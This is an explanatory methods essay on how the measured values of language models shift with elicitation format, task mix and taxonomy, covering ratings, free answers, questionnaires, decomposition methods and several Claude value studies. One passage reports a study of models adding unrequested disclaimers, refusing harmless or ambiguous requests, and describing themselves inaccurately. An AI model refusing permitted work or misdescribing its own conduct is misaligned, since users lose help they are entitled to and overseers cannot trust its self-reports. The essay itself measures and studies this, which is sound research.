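To turn the results into profiles, an automatic scorer gives each text a positive or negative score on each of Schwartz's ten values. The profile is based on the ready-made replies the model favoured in the rating and choice tasks, or on the model's own text when it answered freely. The study covers 35 configurations, each a particular version of a model with fixed settings. Fifteen are base models without instruction tuning, and most of these could not produce valid ratings, so the comparisons use about half of the configurations.

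| Profiles compared | Configurations | Median ρ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 | −0.38 to 0.95 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.43 | −0.48 to 0.66 |
| Choices and free answers | 23 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.70 |

Most profiles stay fairly similar when the method changes from rating to choosing. Profiles from free answers differ more, but they are still closer to the other profiles than the replies in Song and colleagues' study were to the questionnaire results.

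For one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a reply about personal growth and a support network, but in paired comparisons it chose a different reply, whichever order the replies appeared in. Its own answer recommended getting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources. A profile built from any one of these results would suggest different priorities from the others, though none of them is a mistake.

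Part of the advantage of ratings and choices is built into the method. Both profiles use the scorer's values for the same ready-made replies, so if the scorer wrongly labels a reply as "security", the error enters both. Free answers are new texts, so scoring them introduces new errors. The rating prompt also concerns the model's own thoughts, while the free-answer prompt asks what should be done and why. A person might also answer these two prompts differently.

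*STONIC* does not claim that the three formats reveal one shared profile. It set a rule in advance that such a claim needs usable evidence for at least 80% of the material in each of the four collections, and at least 80 situations in each. No configuration met this rule. The main scorer found no value in almost half of the free answers, so much of the evidence was missing. This failure doesn't show that the profiles are unrelated. The median correlations describe only the texts that the scorer could handle, and the rest might look different.

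The same study compared formats situation by situation. It measured how similar the profiles from two formats were for the same situation, then subtracted the similarity for situations paired at random. The median difference was only 0.07 for ratings and free answers, compared with about 0.67 for ratings and choices, based on the results listed for each configuration. A model can therefore have roughly the same overall ranking in two formats even though its answers to particular situations are only weakly related.

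Some results don't depend on the scorer. In the ten configurations that met all the conditions for this test, the model chose the reply it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. When the researchers later offered models a choice between their own free answer and a ready-made reply, the models usually picked their own. The median was 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the ready-made reply) to +1 (always their own). The ready-made replies may leave out the model's preferred recommendation, in which case a forced choice measures a preference among second-best options. Models might also favour familiar phrasing, and this test can't separate the two explanations.

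Published studies don't establish which way forced choice distorts results. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) describes one group that found models' choices to be close to random after correcting for option order and labels. Another group found that cultural differences became clearer when the options were removed, and a third found fairly consistent results with and without them.

### The correlation of 0.037

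*STONIC* also gave its models the 40-item questionnaire, separately from the situations. The correlation between these questionnaire profiles and the free answers was 0.0367 for 14 configurations. Didenko and colleagues cite this as showing virtually no empirical alignment, and use it to justify testing models in only one format instead of merging results from several.

The number is correct. An appendix to *STONIC* reports the same median, with eight of the 14 correlations above zero and a range from −0.18 to 0.46. But the appendix describes the result as expected, because the questionnaire and the free answers differ in their items as well as their format. The figure is a good reason not to average the two profiles, but it doesn't justify trusting a single format, since two measures that disagree could both be poor.

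The result is also close to Song and colleagues' per-token figure of −0.04 and well below their whole-reply figure of 0.31. Both studies compare the 40-item questionnaire with some kind of text, but they use different models and infer values from the text in different ways. Going by these numbers, the questionnaire and the text agree modestly at best.

### Item content or response format

The questionnaire and the rating task in *STONIC* have nearly the same format, a six-step scale of likeness to oneself, but the questionnaire uses portraits of people and the rating task uses replies to situations. The appendix lists average scores for each value, which give a rough idea of how much this difference in content matters. The table shows the ranks.

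| Value | Portraits, rated | Replies to situations, rated | Replies to situations, chosen | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
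| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

The two rating columns, one for portraits and one for replies, correlate at only 0.10 despite sharing a format. Rated and chosen replies, which have the same content in different formats, correlate at 0.83. Conformity moves from ninth place to first when the model rates replies instead of portraits, without any change from rating to writing. If response format were the main cause of the gap between questionnaires and other evidence, we would expect a pattern closer to the opposite.

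This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The portraits have a fixed scoring key, while an automatic scorer assigns values to the replies, so the coding method changes along with the content. The columns also average over different sets of models, from 14 for the portraits to 34 for the free answers. The averages for rated replies all fall between −0.020 and +0.024, so small errors could change their order. Since the rated and chosen replies share the scorer's errors, 0.83 probably overstates how closely they agree.

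When Song and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire items to make the values less obvious but kept the same rating scale, the average agreement between questionnaires and replies went up. This is further evidence that at least some of the effect usually attributed to self-report as a method may come from the kind of sentence that self-report questionnaires contain. A cleaner test would take a portrait and a situation about the same conduct, collect both ratings and free writing for each, and have one coder code all the text.

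### The same questions, read in three ways

Researchers can also keep the questions and options the same and change only how they read the model's answer. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) did this with 206 World Values Survey questions, comparing three ways of measuring how a model spreads its preference over the options. It tested ten instruction-tuned open models and text-completion versions of some of them.

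The token method takes the model's scores for the option letters, such as "A" and "B", at the point where its answer would begin, and converts them into probabilities that add up to one. The sequence method calculates the perplexity of each full option, such as "A. Very important", and gives more weight to options with lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising each token is on average. The text method samples ten answers from the model and counts the options it picks. This is the easiest method to understand but rather coarse, because an option with a 10% probability has about a one in three chance of not appearing in ten answers (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

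The text method still ends with a choice from a list, so it can show whether results hold under small changes in measurement, but not how models answer open questions. Often the results don't hold. Shen and colleagues varied the prompt style, reversed the order of the options and replaced the letters with other labels. These changes shouldn't affect a model's values, but they noticeably changed the answers from all three methods. The sequence method was the most stable, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. In some models, whether the token for "A" includes a leading space can change the preferred answer to more than half of the questions.

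They also compared the survey answers with how models rate concrete actions in scenarios that GPT-4-turbo wrote and GPT-4 checked. In one scenario, for a question about the importance of family, a person's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the home, and the person can prepare a room or look for an assisted living facility nearby. A model that strongly favours "very important" should rate preparing the room more highly. However, the correlations between survey answers and action ratings were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and for smaller models they were sometimes absent or negative. With the text method, two Qwen models reached about 0.4.

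The gap between survey answers and action ratings resembles the gap between questionnaires and replies, but here moving from a general question to a particular case was enough to produce it, without any free text. The scenarios may explain some of the weak agreement, since a model both wrote and approved them, and some people who put family first would choose the facility for good reasons.

### Asking a model to play somebody else

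The elicitation method also affects how instructions change a profile. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as, for example, an elderly person or a left-wing person, and compared the resulting shifts with differences between groups in the European Social Survey. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the shifts and the group differences have the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire. It was −0.03 for the reply probabilities, because the replies changed but not in the way that the human groups differ.

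Shen and colleagues found something similar when they added a country to the prompt. The token probabilities usually moved furthest towards the survey answers of people in that country, while the text answers of several models, including Llama 3.1-70B, hardly moved. A researcher who used only a questionnaire or token probabilities could conclude that models imitate social groups well, and one who read what models write could conclude that they don't. The effect of the instruction depends on the elicitation method (a statistical interaction), so no single figure for the effect of elicitation would describe models both with and without an assigned role.

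### A questionnaire without borrowed categories

All the comparisons so far use categories made for people. Perhaps a model's self-ratings fail to match its behaviour because "hedonism" and "tradition" are the wrong categories for a chatbot, and better categories would make the two agree. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested a version of this idea.

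He wrote 300 items about things that language models do and people seldom do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. A factor analysis, which groups items that models tend to answer alike, reduced 240 of the items to five traits measured by 100 of them. High scorers on the five traits describe themselves as follows:

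- responsiveness: adapting to the user, with structured and engaged answers
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment
- guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
- boldness: being original, confident and opinionated
- verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help

This questionnaire is good by the usual internal standards. Answers to the items for each trait are highly consistent, and the five traits reappeared in the second half of the runs.

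To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 ordinary requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 answers. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these answers on the five traits, and three language models rated all the answers except those from their own developers' models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
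|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges largely agree on how models differ, but models' descriptions of themselves hardly match people's ratings. The mean agreement between self-descriptions and people's ratings is 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Guardedness is the clearest example because people rated it most consistently. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

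Contreras also corrects for noise, which the study of reply probabilities does not. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates what it would be without noise in either measure. For verbosity, this raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71. For the other four traits, the corrected correlations stay between −0.18 and 0.26, so unreliable ratings don't explain the gap. Even for verbosity the agreement is doubtful, since the models that called themselves wordy didn't reliably write longer answers (0.12).

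Replacing borrowed human categories with ones designed for language models mostly didn't bring self-report and behaviour together, which counts against the view that the gap is only a taxonomy problem. Contreras concludes that self-report and open-ended behaviour are largely decoupled in current models. One possible reason is that training after the initial phase teaches a model to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making it behave that way.

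The result doesn't rule out an effect of the taxonomy. Contreras doesn't report how well a questionnaire with human categories would predict the same human ratings, so the gap might have been larger with those categories. The five traits also come from patterns in the questionnaire answers. Categories built from the 2,500 written answers might have been different, and perhaps closer to the self-reports.

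This comparison also mixes content and format, because the questionnaire uses general statements and a five-point scale while the behaviour comes from chat. Contreras also wrote scenario items with four options for the same intended dimensions. The models' order on these items was unrelated to their order on the direct statements (mean correlation −0.07), so the two forms of self-report did not agree even with each other.

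Contreras's traits are also modes of conduct, not values in Schwartz's sense. A model could give long answers out of concern for the user, concern for accuracy, or habit. His correlations also measure something different, since he ranks 25 models on one trait, while Song and colleagues and *STONIC* rank ten values within one model. Each model might correctly report that it cares more about honesty than pleasure, yet the models could still be ranked in the wrong order on each value if some exaggerate more than others. We therefore can't read his 0.09 as a worse result than 0.31.

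He found that self-reported responsiveness correlates at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with human ratings, though both groups rated answers from the same set. The difference comes from one uncorrected test on 25 models (*p* = 0.04), so it may not replicate. If it does, a study that compared self-ratings with model-coded answers would find that elicitation makes little difference on this trait, but human ratings would not support that conclusion.

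## Measuring and removing the effect of task mix

Practical and epistemic values made up 53.6% of the labels in the Claude transcripts. A common explanation is that people use Claude mostly for coding, which requires efficiency, clarity and thoroughness from any model. This explanation is right only if coding dominated the conversations in the study and practical values lose their lead when coding is removed.

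### How much of the use is coding

Anthropic tracks what people do with Claude in its Economic Index reports. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by the occupation in which people normally do such work. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) also sorted them by what Claude produced. OpenAI has published topic shares for ChatGPT, and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises an older set that includes programming.

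| Traffic | Unit | Coding or technical share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversations | 35% on tasks of computer and mathematical occupations |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Conversations | About a sixth produced code or other technical work |
| ChatGPT, individual accounts | Messages | 4.2% on programming |

(Cowork is Anthropic's product for longer office tasks.) The two Claude figures differ partly because one classifies tasks by occupation and the other classifies outputs. If someone asks what an error message means, the task belongs to a computing occupation but the output is an explanation. Explanations were the most common output in the June edition, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Coding is a large part of Claude chat by either measure, but well under half.

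ChatGPT's chat traffic contains much less coding. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gives no share for coding, but it reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are the most common uses and that multimedia accounts for 7.8% of messages. In the older figures, practical guidance had 29%, and writing and information-seeking had 24% each. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% to around 5% of messages. These numbers exclude business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from chat. Shares of messages also aren't directly comparable with shares of conversations, since one long coding session can contain dozens of messages.

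Coding makes up a larger share of traffic through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software call the model, than of traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic reported this difference as early as September 2025. The trade site PPC Land reports that between August 2025 and the March 2026 edition, the share of computer and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai. If these are relative changes, the Claude.ai share was about 43% in August. Part of the API's coding share comes from Anthropic's counting method, because its coding tool, Claude Code, splits a job into many small calls and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task.

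Huang and colleagues sampled only Claude.ai for *Values in the Wild*, so API traffic cannot explain the profile they report. The usage figures above also date from at least several months after their February 2025 sample, so they give only a rough idea of what it contained.

### What the subjectivity filter left in

Huang and colleagues analysed only the 44.0% of conversations that passed their subjectivity filter. Even within coding, the filter keeps some tasks and removes others. Its prompt lists debugging a function as a mostly objective request, because the code has to work, so debugging should drop out. Asking how to architect an application or scale a database counts as mostly subjective, so software architecture stays in. Similarly, the filter should drop a request for a financial report and keep one for a marketing strategy.

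The filter therefore changes both the amount and the kind of coding in the sample. Planning a system involves weighing cost against reliability and speed against ease of maintenance, so it probably gives an annotator more practical values to label than fixing a missing bracket does.

Coding's share of the filtered sample depends on how often coding requests pass the filter. Suppose that 35% of requests concern coding and 44% of all requests pass. If 20% of coding requests pass, coding makes up 16% of the filtered sample (0.35 × 0.20 / 0.44). For coding to make up half, 63% of coding requests would have to pass, compared with 34% of all other requests. This seems unlikely if the filter does remove debugging requests.

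The paper doesn't give the true task shares. Claude 3.5 Haiku named the task in each conversation, and the researchers clustered the answers into 6,745 narrow tasks, 458 broader ones and 30 top-level ones. They give shares for only two of these, both from a separate sample of Claude 3 Opus conversations. They describe their public dataset as containing the taxonomy and the frequency of each value, and don't mention task shares.

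Other figures in the paper still give a rough upper limit on software's share of the main sample. For every conversation, a coder recorded how the assistant responded to the user's values, with one option for conversations that had no values to respond to. The coder chose this option for 35.7% of the main sample, but for 70.3% of the conversations in the top-level software cluster. If software's share is *s*, software conversations with this label make up 0.703 × *s* of the sample. That can't exceed 0.357, so *s* can't be more than about 51%.

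Software's share could reach that limit only if the option were absent from all other tasks, but its rate in creative writing was 12.1%. If the other tasks together had that rate, software's share would be 41%. At a rate of 20%, it would be 31%. Some coding may be in other clusters, such as one for data analysis, so the total could be somewhat higher. But these figures are hard to reconcile with a sample that is mostly coding.

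Coding could still be the reason practical values rank first, even if it supplies a minority of the labels. Suppose software supplied 30% of all value labels and half of its labels were practical. Practical values would then make up only 23% of the labels from other tasks, compared with 31.4% overall, and might lose first place. If 35% of software's labels were practical, the figure for other tasks would be 30%, so excluding software would change little. Huang and colleagues don't give the shares of the five top categories by task, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

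Creative writing offers some evidence that coding isn't the whole explanation. In the main sample, the two most frequent values in fiction requests are professionalism and helpfulness, even though these requests have little to do with software. Emotional authenticity is third, and technical excellence, which is fourth in software, isn't in the top five.

### Comparing two models at the same mix

With rates for each task, researchers can remove the effect of the mix by standardisation, which means recomputing an overall rate with a fixed task mix. Take two models, A and B, with these invented results:

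| Task | Share of A's conversations | Practical values in A | Share of B's conversations | Practical values in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Writing | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Advice | 20% | 20% | 60% | 30% |
| Overall | | 59% | | 40% |

A's overall rate of practical values is 19 points higher than B's, but A's rate is higher only in coding and is lower in advice. Standardising applies the same task mix to both models. It multiplies each model's rate for a task by that task's share of the mix, then adds up the results. The next table does this for four possible mixes.

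| Mix (coding / writing / advice) | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own: 50 / 30 / 20 | 59% | 56% | +3 |
| B's own: 10 / 30 / 60 | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Average of the two: 30 / 30 / 40 | 47% | 48% | −1 |
| Equal thirds | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Every mix removes most of the 19-point gap, but which model appears more practical depends on the mix. The difference between the models varies by task (an interaction), so no single number can describe it for every mix.

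The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 for splitting such a gap into two parts. Let *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* be the shares of task *i* in the two models' conversations, and *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* the rates of practical values in that task. Then

*R*_A − *R*_B = Σ*ᵢ* (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)(*pᵢ* + *qᵢ*)/2 + Σ*ᵢ* (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)(*aᵢ* + *bᵢ*)/2

The first sum is the part due to task mix. It multiplies the difference in each task's share by the average rate for that task. The second sum is the part due to behaviour, and it multiplies the difference in rates by the average share. Here are the results in percentage points:

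| Task | Task mix | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 0.75 = +30 | 10 × 0.30 = +3 |
| Writing | 0 | 0 |
| Advice | −40 × 0.25 = −10 | −10 × 0.40 = −4 |
| Total | +20 | −1 |

The two totals always add up to the gap, which is 19 points here. The difference in task mix more than accounts for it. The behaviour total of −1 equals the difference at the average mix in the previous table, and in both figures, opposite differences between tasks can cancel out. A reader who saw only the −1 would think the models behave almost identically, although they differ by 10 points in coding and by 10 points the other way in advice. A study should therefore publish the rates for each task along with the decomposition.

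Standardisation also magnifies noise in rare tasks. If B's sample has 100 conversations, only ten are about coding, and a rate of 70% based on ten conversations has a standard error of about 14 points. Coding makes up half of A's mix, so it adds about 7 points of uncertainty to B's standardised overall rate. If B had no coding conversations, there would be no coding rate to use.

The right task mix depends on the research question. Someone who wants to know which values users encounter should keep the real mix, because a user who asks only about code does see a lot of practical values. A fixed mix is for comparing models, or one model over time.

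Anthropic made this kind of split for autonomy, rather than values, in its June 2026 Economic Index. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude's average autonomy was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. For example, producing a blog post took 13 rounds in the median chat or Cowork conversation, but one prompt in the median Claude Code session. The remaining third came from a different mix of outputs. The same split could be made for each of the five top-level value categories.

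### Opus and Sonnet on matched tasks

Huang and colleagues made a partial attempt at such a comparison by setting their main sample, which is mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beside separate samples of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. Opus seemed more "values-laden" because it strongly supported and strongly resisted users' values more often. But its tasks also differed. Academic writing made up 17.2% of them and creative writing 15.3%, and 62.1% of its conversations passed the subjectivity filter, compared with 43.1% for 3.7 Sonnet.

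To control for task, the researchers looked for corresponding top-level clusters in the three samples and compared the models on creative writing and software development.

| Response to the user's values | Main sample | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support, all tasks | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
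| Strong resistance, all tasks | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus's tendencies persist when they control for task. The table supports this for creative writing, where Opus gives strong support much more often than the other models. In software, it does so slightly less often. Opus doesn't show extra resistance in either task, so its higher overall resistance must come from tasks that the paper doesn't break down. It could reflect Opus's behaviour in those tasks, or the share of people who brought it requests that any Claude model would refuse.

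The matching is also loose because the researchers clustered each sample separately, so the clusters correspond only in name. The software cluster for Opus is called "Assist with software development and technical debugging", while the one for the main sample mentions systems engineering. If the Opus name is accurate, the filter let a fair amount of debugging through.

The frequencies of single values are harder to interpret. In software conversations, the frequency of helpfulness is 17.5% for Opus and 9.0% for the main sample, but across all tasks it is 10.5% for Opus and about 24% for the main sample. Huang and colleagues give no denominator for the task-level percentages, which may be shares of labels instead of conversations. Their privacy tool also discards any label that appears in only a few conversations. This could remove more of the rare labels from the Opus sample, which has only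 9,218 conversations, and inflate the shares of the common ones.

The researchers stopped at two tasks because of the same privacy rules. The tool releases totals, not individual conversations, so they could break down each model's conversations by only one other attribute at a time. Full standardisation requires breaking them down by both value and task.

### Anthropic's study of July 2026

For its next study, Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in equal numbers from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and from the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, or roughly 5,000 for each pair of model and language. This keeps a model from appearing warm just because it has more Hindi-speaking users. The sample is not balanced by task, so the researchers controlled statistically for each conversation's task, topic and user-expressed values.

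The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked the labelling of the 339 values by hand and on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The researchers then used dimensionality reduction, which looks for a few combinations of values that capture as much as possible of how conversations differ. If positive framing and encouragement tend to appear together, and accuracy and rigour tend to appear without them, one number can place a conversation between the two groups. The study has four such axes:

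- deference or caution: accommodating the user, or guarding against harm
- warmth or rigour: encouragement, or accuracy and precision
- depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked
- candour or execution: being open about uncertainty, or delivering a polished result

The four axes capture 15% of the variation between conversations. According to The Decoder, this is 15% of what remains after the controls, so most of the remaining variation lies outside the axes. The ends of an axis aren't always opposites, since depth and brevity can appear in the same conversation.

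Each model's position is its average distance from the mean of all conversations, in standard deviations. Opus 4.7 leans towards caution by 0.24 and towards depth by 0.23. Sonnet 4.6 leans towards warmth by 0.17 and towards deference and brevity by 0.14 each. Opus 4.6 leans towards rigour by 0.10, deference by 0.09 and brevity by 0.08. The largest distance between two models is 0.38 standard deviations, between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on the axis from deference to caution. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Anthropic calls the differences small relative to the variation between conversations.

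Anthropic writes that Opus 4.7 leans most towards rigour, but it should lean that way less than Opus 4.6. With equal sample sizes, the three models' positions on an axis must average zero, which would put Opus 4.7 about 0.07 towards rigour.

Claude's responses also differ by language, most of all in warmth and candour. Claude is warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. The study weights each language equally, so its averages don't describe what a typical user sees.

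The study gives good evidence that models from one company differ in expressed values beyond what the recorded tasks explain. It doesn't test whether the task mix is why practical values are the most common. All positions are relative to the average conversation, so the comparison can't show how common a value is if all three models express it equally often. The models' positions could be the same whether they all showed helpfulness in 90% of their conversations or in 10%.

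### What statistical controls can miss

Anthropic names the controls in the main text but leaves the method to an appendix. The usual method is regression, though Anthropic may have used another. Researchers predict how often a value appears from the task, topic and user's values, then analyse the difference between the actual result and the prediction. If rigour appears in 60% of coding conversations, a coding conversation where the model shows rigour scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and one where it doesn't scores −0.6. A model with a positive average shows more rigour than expected for its tasks.

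A simple regression estimates a single model effect across all tasks, so it can hide an interaction, as the decomposition did. For the invented models A and B, with samples of equal size, it would estimate that A is about 1.7 points less practical than B and would not show that the difference reverses between coding and advice.

Coarse task labels are a more serious problem. Suppose two models behave identically, showing warmth in 80% of conversations about relationships and 20% of conversations about tax, and both topics are labeled "advice". If relationships make up 75% of the advice conversations for one model and 25% for the other, the models show warmth in 65% and 35% of their advice conversations. Controlling for task does not remove this 30-point gap, which looks like a difference in character.

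Topic labels help here because they can separate conversations about relationships from those about tax, but finer labels leave fewer conversations for each comparison. The 308,210 conversations in the 2025 study average about 10,000 for each of the 30 top-level tasks and about 46 for each of the 6,745 narrow ones. Researchers could run the analysis at several levels of detail. If the difference between two models keeps shrinking as the labels get finer, even the finest labels have probably not removed all of the task effect.

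Users also choose their models. In the June 2026 Economic Index, only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations used Opus models. People who pick Opus may bring harder or riskier problems even within one narrow task. For example, one conversation labeled "business plan" might concern a lemonade stand, and another a loan secured on somebody's house. Opus 4.7's extra warnings could partly reflect such differences.

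### What they can wrongly remove

Controlling for the user's values makes sense if the user expressed them before the model responded. A person who asks for a blunt critique will probably get more candour, and that extra candour shouldn't be attributed to the model's values. But users also respond to the model. Someone might ask for help with an investment, read the model's warning about losing the money, and reply that they do want to be careful. A coder who reads the whole conversation could record caution as one of the user's values. Controlling for it would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

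The loss can be large. Suppose models X and Y have the same users and tasks, but X warns of risks in 60% of conversations and Y in 20%. Users mention caution only after a warning, and they do so in half of the conversations that contain one. Users then mention caution in 30 of every 100 conversations with X and 10 of every 100 with Y.

| | Model X | Model Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings, all conversations | 60% | 20% | 40 |
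| Warnings where the user expresses caution | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Warnings where the user doesn't | 43% | 11% | 32 |

Standardising to the average share of cautious users, which is 20%, gives a difference of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 32, or about 26 points. The true difference is 40, so the control removes more than a third of it.

We don't know how often this happens in real conversations. In the 2025 study, the assistant and the user shared a value in about 20% of the supportive conversations in which the user expressed one. The overlap was 69.1% for professionalism. Huang and colleagues assume that the assistant mostly follows the user, because the user speaks first. But they acknowledge that their method doesn't record whose value came first, so some of the overlap could come from users following the assistant.

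Researchers can avoid most of this by taking the user's values, the task and the topic from the user's first message, before the model has replied. This loses some information, since a first message may be only "hi" or describe only part of what the user wants. Reporting the results with and without the control for user values would at least show how much they depend on it.

The subjectivity filter has a related weakness. Its prompt contains the whole conversation and asks whether the task required subjective judgments. If one model brings ethical considerations into a factual question and another just answers it, the filter might keep the first conversation and drop the second. Both models would then show values in most of the remaining conversations, and the comparison would understate how much they differ. Filtering on the first message would be safer here too.

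### Why a bottom-up taxonomy keeps the marks of its tasks

Standardisation applies a set of categories to a fixed task mix, but the categories may have come from a different mix. A bottom-up scheme can contain only the values that came up in its source conversations. Huang and colleagues distinguish personal autonomy, team autonomy, patient autonomy and learner autonomy. If nobody had asked about healthcare in the week they sampled, their list would not include "patient autonomy". The privacy tool strengthens this effect by removing rare labels, which will often come from uncommon tasks.

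Clustering adds to the imbalance. K-means lowers the sum of squared distances between labels and their centres, so it tends to put more centres where there are more labels. Suppose 300 software labels lie at an average squared distance of 1 from their centre, and 30 labels from conversations about grief lie at an average of 4 from theirs. The software group contributes 300 to the sum and the grief group 120. If splitting a group halves its contribution, splitting software lowers the sum by 150 and splitting grief lowers it by 60, so k-means tends to split software even though the grief labels are much more varied.

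Huang and colleagues used k-means only as a first step, to group the labels into neighbourhoods. Claude 3.5 Haiku then removed duplicate categories, and the algorithm assigned each label to the best-fitting category. Removing duplicates may reduce the imbalance, but the categories still depend on which labels came from the source conversations.

Having several labels for similar values can affect a profile based on shares of labels. In the 2025 study, "technical excellence", "technical competence" and "technical precision" are separate values. A single answer about software could receive all three, while a kind and careful reply about a bereavement might receive only "compassion". The share of practical values would then partly reflect how many labels the coder has for technical quality. Counting each top-level category at most once per conversation would remove this source of error.

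The July 2026 study also inherited its categories, applying a condensed version of the February 2025 list to conversations from May 2026. Usage had changed in the meantime. Between November 2025 and February 2026 alone, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, according to PPC Land. Reusing the list lets Anthropic compare the three models using the same categories, but any value that appears only in newer kinds of conversation has no category.

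A better procedure would build the categories from a balanced sample and test them on tasks that played no part in building them:

1. Draw the same number of conversations from each task, for example 1,000 each from coding, writing, personal advice and study help. Label the values in all of them.
2. Leave out one task and build the categories from the others.
3. Use these categories to code the task that was left out, and record how often the coder finds a value that fits none of them. Repeat this for each task.
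4. Build one scheme from coding alone and another from advice alone, with the same number of categories. Then use both to sort the value labels from a third task, such as writing.

Balancing the task mix also requires deciding what counts as one task. For example, splitting advice into relationship, health and money advice would triple its weight. The tests in steps 2 and 3 matter more than finding a perfectly neutral mix, because they show directly where the categories fail.

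For the comparison in step 4, researchers can check whether the two schemes agree on placing each pair of labels in the same category or in different ones. Two unrelated schemes, each with five categories of equal size, would agree on 68% of pairs by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing by the largest possible value of that difference. With these category sizes, 80% agreement gives an index of (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

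That number needs a baseline, because clustering the same material twice can give different categories. Researchers could split the coding conversations at random into two halves, each the size of the advice sample, build a scheme from each, and compare the two schemes on the writing labels. If they also score about 0.4, the disagreement between the coding and advice schemes is mainly evidence of unstable clustering rather than of a task effect. If they score 0.8, the source tasks have shaped the categories, and a profile in those categories still reflects the original task mix after standardisation.

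## Changing only the taxonomy: coding the same responses twice

A taxonomy shaped by old conversations may still lead to the right conclusion about new ones. Researchers can test this by having one coder label the same responses under two taxonomies, which measures the scheme effect directly. Several studies come close to this test, but there seems to be no published study that uses it to compare Schwartz's scheme with a bottom-up scheme on real chat transcripts.

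### The procedure

1. Decide which conclusion to test, and write down how to calculate it under each scheme. Two schemes with ten and 26 categories allow dozens of comparisons, and a few of these will change by chance.
2. Collect the responses once and freeze them, along with the prompts, model versions and settings. Models rarely write the same answer twice, so asking them again for the second scheme would change the material. Remove anything that reveals which model wrote a response.
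3. Choose two or more taxonomies, for example Schwartz's ten values and the 26 middle-level categories from *Values in the Wild*. Build any new bottom-up scheme from other responses, because a scheme fitted to the test material has an unfair advantage.
4. Write codebooks of equal detail. If each Schwartz value has a definition, an example and a near miss that doesn't count, each bottom-up category needs the same.
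5. Have the same coder label every response under each scheme, in separate passes and in random order. A model should start a new session each time so that its first labels can't influence its second ones.
6. Allow "none of these" under every scheme.
7. Repeat each pass once without changing the scheme. If the coder changes 15 labels in 100 on the repeat, a similar number of changes between schemes is no surprise.

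The coding rule also has to stay the same, and published prompts use different rules. *Growth First, Care Second?* has the coder name only the most dominant value behind each option in a dilemma. One prompt in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) has the coder judge how far the response supports or opposes one Schwartz value at a time, with a neutral label in the middle. In *Values in the Wild*, the coder listed every value it found.

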